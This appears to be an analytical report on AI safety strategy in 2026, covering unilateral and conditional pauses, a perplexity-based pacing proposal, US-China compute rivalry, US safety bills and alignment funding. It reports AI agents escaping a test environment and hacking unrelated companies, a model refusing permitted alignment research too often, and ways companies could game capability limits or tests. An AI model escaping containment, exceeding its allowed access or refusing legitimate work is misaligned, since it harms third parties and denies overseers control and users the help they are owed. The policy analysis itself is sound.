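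Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if one happens. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 50% if careful companies lead and 35% if they have dropped out. If they stay in the race, the overall chance of survival is 54%. To match that, dropping out would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 35%. But if careful leadership only raises the chance of survival without a pause from 35% to 40%, raising the chance of a pause to 18% would be enough. The choice depends on how much careful companies improve the odds by leading, and on how much their departure would move governments toward a pause.

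Mowshowitz concedes that preparing in case a global pause fails is Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who resign and explain why do raise awareness. He tentatively expects moderate forms of SURA to help on balance, even if the world ends up with Plan C.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate. Any company or country can say this about itself. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and a rule under which each side races because it trusts itself fails that test. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply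 in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

Buterin is right that a company's good opinion of itself is poor evidence. In the payoff table, both companies think they are the more careful one, and they can't both be right. But this doesn't show that careful companies should leave, because some companies may be more careful than others, and outsiders can partly check which ones are.

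In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes the proposal closest to a shift of compute. He argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research, and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and invites others to improve on it. If nobody follows, the company starts training again.

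A conditional pause limits what the company can lose and gives rivals a reason to expect restraint, which could be decisive in a stag hunt. Its weak point is the decision to resume. Irving himself points out that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, which companies rarely do. The company would also benefit from concluding that nobody had followed, and a rival who expected the pause to end within weeks could wait it out. Still, argument alone can't settle whether others would follow, and a short pause with a review date would test this while delaying the company by weeks.

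### What staff and companies have asked for

The companies have mostly asked for ways to slow down together. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

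The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research, in case they become necessary. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it believed that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

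In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. He was worried about recursive self-improvement and about the escaped OpenAI agents, which he thought had behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

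Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. In November he repeated that he considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

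Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives drive a dangerous race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when guided by the company that is winning. The leading company does gain if every company keeps its current position. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

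On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested how such limits might work, The Next Web reported. Companies would agree on how far AI may surpass human ability, and would raise the limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They proposed to measure this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

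Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A limit based on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make an agent much better at long programming projects without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Both companies now accept the idea of measuring progress in order to restrain it, but neither has said it will hold back first.

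### Rivalry with China

An agreement among American companies would still leave Chinese ones free to continue. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the United States could tolerate this because its main advantage is in compute rather than research. It has about nine times as much compute as China, but its research lead is only a few months.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That speed advantage is close to the square root of 3.5, the same relation Gan uses. If both companies devoted the same share of compute to research, the American one could move 71% of its research compute to safety and security before its research slowed to its competitor's pace.

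The rest of the advantage comes from using AI. If the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each spends half a unit on research, 8.5 units remain for American users and half a unit for Chinese ones, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that half a unit covers all American research. If four companies each spent that much, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

Pacing might also slow a company less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. Parrack adds that a slowdown would give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise wipe out a lead overnight. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to "distil",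 which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. If the 9 American units were split equally among five companies and China put its single unit into one project, each American company would have 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project and do research about 1.3 times as fast. Each company would still have an advantage, but it could give up much less of its research before losing that advantage.

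Export controls on chips might also fail during the slowdown. If China's compute tripled relative to America's, a leading company's 3.5-fold compute advantage would shrink to about 1.2-fold, and its research would be only 8% faster. Pacing therefore depends on the controls more than racing does, and Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating with China.

The remaining objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. An American company that does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rivals could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months, provided that AI helped both sides equally. But the side with better models gets more help from them. If that made Chinese research 1.9 times as fast as before, the gap would stop closing because the two sides would be moving at the same speed. A slowdown would be safest early in the takeoff period, when AI contributes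 less to research and a small lead is easier to recover.

Carlsmith thinks restraint is much harder between countries than between companies in one country, where a government can bind them all. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or benefit authoritarian states. But he doesn't dismiss it, because the United States and China might be in a stag hunt too, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both. As a small step, they have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, through which each side could at least learn sooner when the other has reason to stop.

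## What can governments, funders and independent researchers change?

Outsiders can't reassign an AI company's chips, but they can make safety research more rewarding for the company or do some of it themselves. Legislators can require evidence of safety before a model goes on sale. Funders can pay for research that companies neglect, and researchers can choose what to work on and for whom. Grants pay for only a tiny part of the compute involved, so laws have much more influence than grants over the rest.

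### Public money for alignment research

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened an international fund of over £15 million on July 30, 2025 (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million (UK government, *The Alignment Project*). Amazon added £5 million in cloud computing credits (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025), and the programme also offered venture capital to startups. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the conditional pause described earlier, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's launch statement.

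By February 2026 the total had grown to over £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (Capacity, 2026). The programme supported 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each if the whole sum goes to them. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, so about one in 13 succeeded. According to both articles, a second round was expected in 2026. But AISI considers a similar programme unlikely that year, according to its page for *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

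AISI has also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in all, for research on "systemic" safety (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). These projects study what happens when hospitals or energy grids depend on AI. Most of this safety research is not alignment research.

The £27 million is worth about $36 million. If safety gets the 4.4% of Anthropic's compute estimated earlier, the company spends that much on safety compute in roughly a week. The comparison understates what the grants can do, because they pay mainly for people, and many of the projects are in mathematics, economics or cognitive science, where a few good researchers need little compute. But the British programme is too small to make up for a company that neglects safety. About a fifth of its money also comes from OpenAI, although AISI awards the grants.

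### What the US bills would do

The White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The main proposals before Congress in late 2026 would instead regulate the companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

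| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limits on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Not addressed directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Not addressed directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm others | The regulator could require them |

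None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could still pass SB 27. The FRONTIER Act changed recently on this point. Its July version aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills mentions no minimum share of compute for safety and no new money for alignment research. The bills would move effort toward safety indirectly, by making it expensive for a company to lack evidence that its model is safe. If a delayed release would cost a company $2 billion, and better evidence would lower the chance of a delay from 30% to 10%, that evidence would be worth $400 million to the company. But the company would buy whatever evidence satisfied the regulator. If a good score on a familiar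 set of tests were enough, it could get that score without making the model safer in situations the tests don't cover.

Liability avoids part of this problem because it depends on what a model does after the tests. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer whose agents hacked another company would be liable for the damage even if it had not intended the attack. This would give companies a good reason to prevent moderate harm, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no company can pay for damage far greater than its own value.

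The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses recursive self-improvement. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make companies limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on resources would work much like the caps on capability research discussed earlier. It too would require audited accounts and would not guarantee that the freed compute goes to safety.

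Most of these measures would start only 18 months after the bill passes. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the dates by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, which might stop a dangerous model but would not produce alignment research. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors. The sponsors were asking experts for comments in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Shortening the 18-month delay would probably do more for safety than most other changes to the text.

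### Paying for people or for AI labour

The average Alignment Project grant is about $600,000. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, the grant could pay four people for a year. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic's agents cost in the April experiment, it could instead pay for about 27,000 hours of agent work, more than a full-time employee works in 13 years. However, someone has to choose the agents' problems and check their results. If one researcher can properly direct and check $50,000 of agent work a year, the best use of the grant is to employ three researchers and spend the remaining $150,000 on agents. Hiring a fourth researcher would leave no money for agents, and spending more on agents would produce work that nobody had time to check.

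The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa thinks grants should change accordingly. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts research into four kinds:

- carrying out a fully specified experiment or proof;
- open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test;
- turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as what exactly would count as deceptive alignment;
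- judging which directions matter.

In March he expected AI to do nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to make people at most about twice as fast at formulating precise questions over the next 18 months. He therefore advised grantmakers to fund open-ended work and the formulation of questions instead of routine implementation. He also wanted research infrastructure built now, so that senior researchers with good judgement could direct many more experiments.

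The first forecast may have been somewhat too optimistic. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them, though not all the tasks were fully specified. But in mathematics, AI has moved faster than Africa expected. He thought the automation of well-specified theory might lag 6 to 12 months behind that of experiments, which would keep human theorists essential for longer. Vitalik Buterin notes that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Funders now have less reason to pay theorists to find proofs, and more reason to pay them to work out which theorems would help us understand real AI systems.

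Junior researchers usually learn judgement by doing routine work, so if funders follow this advice and stop paying for that work, the field may have fewer senior researchers in five years. This would matter much more if the crisis comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Africa himself has low confidence in the recommendation to hire many people with good research judgement.

### How fast to spend

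The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to the announcement of its first 60 projects. If a new programme opened in December 2026 and followed the same schedule, it would announce its projects in July 2027, and their results would come later. A funder who fears a crisis in 2027 should therefore mostly extend grants to existing teams, which can start work at once.

Short timelines also weaken the case for saving money for later. If there is a 40% chance that the crisis comes within a year, money saved until next year has only a 60% chance of being useful. It would have to buy 67% more safety research then than it would now to make waiting worthwhile (1 / 0.6 is about 1.67). If the chance of a crisis is 10%, an increase of 11% is enough.

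A dollar is unlikely to buy 67% more research from humans in a year's time than it does now, but it might buy that much more from AI. If agents did twice as much good research per dollar next year, a dollar saved for them would be worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times as much as a dollar spent on them now. A funder could therefore spend quickly on staff, measurements and software, while saving some money for better agents. This works only if the staff are ready when the agents become available and there is still time to use the results. Forethought points out that new organisations need years to learn to use large sums well, which is another reason to fund some of them before they seem necessary.

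### Research without the strongest models

Much of the research described so far needs no special access. In Anthropic's August study, each attempt took one chip and about half an hour. If a chip costs $3 an hour, 150 attempts would cost $225. The agents would add $960, so an outsider could repeat the search for one kind of failure for about $1,200, not counting the compute for scoring. Independent researchers can also design benchmarks, study how well people catch an AI's errors, and look for mistakes in the companies' published safety arguments.

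Outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether a method works on the most capable models. When Anthropic tried one of its agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain nearly vanished. Only Anthropic could discover this, because no one else could train that model. Buying more compute helps little. Amazon gave the Alignment Project £5 million in credits, which is worth about an hour and a half of Anthropic's total compute spending.

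Outsiders also can't study models that companies use internally but haven't released, and these may be the first to automate AI research. They rarely see evidence that a company prefers not to publish, such as the withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Even the models they can use may refuse to help with alignment research, as Africa reports Claude does too often.

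Governments can require companies to give outsiders more access to their models. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. But auditors may not be allowed to retrain a model or publish the results, so a law could usefully grant access for research as well. Auditing will also compete with research for the same people. If six companies each needed ten auditors with a background in AI safety, those 60 people would equal a tenth of everyone who worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025.

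### Whether to join a company

A researcher can get access by taking an alignment job at a leading company, but some people who worry about AI refuse such jobs. They doubt that methods for aligning current models will work on superintelligence. They think this research mainly helps companies release products sooner and makes alarming failures rarer, so people have less reason to demand a pause.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, considers this a fair debate about which research to do but a bad reason to turn down a job. He argues that refusing would not slow the company at all, because an equally skilled engineer who doesn't care about the danger would take the position. He adds that a worried employee can influence decisions from inside, and that resigning attracts more attention than never applying. He advises people to announce publicly, before they start, what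 would make them resign.

His argument also implies that a researcher who is hired instead of an equally skilled candidate can improve the company's research only by making different decisions than that candidate would have, such as studying a method that might work on superintelligence instead of hiding a flaw in the current product. Someone who would have no say in such decisions has much less reason to join.

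### Aligning AI or slowing it down

Donors and researchers must also decide how much money and effort to put into alignment and how much into slowing AI. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, and the online author cousin_it debated this in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). They exchanged statements in private, revised them in response to each other and published only the final versions. By then each had convinced the other on many points, so the published positions are closer together than their first ones. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI, outlines both statements but leaves some points unattributed.

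cousin_it thinks people undervalue activism for a slowdown. AI companies move faster than the society around them can respond, and campaigners can make a technology safer without working on it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, for example, never worked on car technology, yet cars became safer. cousin_it would therefore move some money from alignment to activism.

Herd thinks the answer depends on the project and that such broad arguments can't settle it. He built simple mathematical models, with a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. Earlier, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he had said the choice depends mostly on how hard alignment is: if it is very hard, humanity must stop, and if it is easier, people should mainly work on alignment. A reader replied that difficulty isn't the only factor, since even someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may want governments to end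 the race.

Some alignment work may do more harm than good because it hides evidence of misalignment. In an invented example, a slowdown would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a funder has $10 million to spend.

| Use of the money | Direct change in risk | Change in the chance of a slowdown | Total change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a slowdown | None | +1 point | −0.2 points |
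| Alignment project | −0.3 points | None | −0.3 points |
| Alignment project that hides a visible failure | −0.3 points | −2 points | +0.1 points |

The alignment project is the best choice in the second row and the worst in the third, although its direct benefit is the same in both. There is some evidence that visible failures change politics. When Jacobs and her co-sponsors announced the SAFE AI Act, she referred to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer cited recent incidents as a reason to hurry. In one real case of training hiding a failure, Google accidentally penalized shortcuts.

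But holding back alignment work until failures frighten people would be extremely dangerous, because the first failure that frightens them enough could also be unrecoverable. According to Barlark, one of the statements compares this to playing chicken with the headlights off.

Herd and cousin_it eventually agreed that people should work urgently on both alignment and a slowdown, and on better ways to choose between them. A rough figure for resignations also came out of the debate. Ideally, fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit publicly, along with a larger number of capability researchers. Herd worries that if everyone who fears the technology leaves, only optimists will remain to make the decisions. The figure is hard to use as career advice because someone deciding whether to resign doesn't know how many colleagues will do the same.

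cousin_it and Herd still differ on how to decide what to fund next. cousin_it favours activism on general grounds, before anyone has compared particular projects, while Herd wants an estimate for each project. Herd's approach is better in principle, but the estimates depend on whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. Herd considers this the most important question to work on and admits that current answers are largely guesswork. Until someone has a better answer, funders can at least avoid projects that would make failures harder to see.
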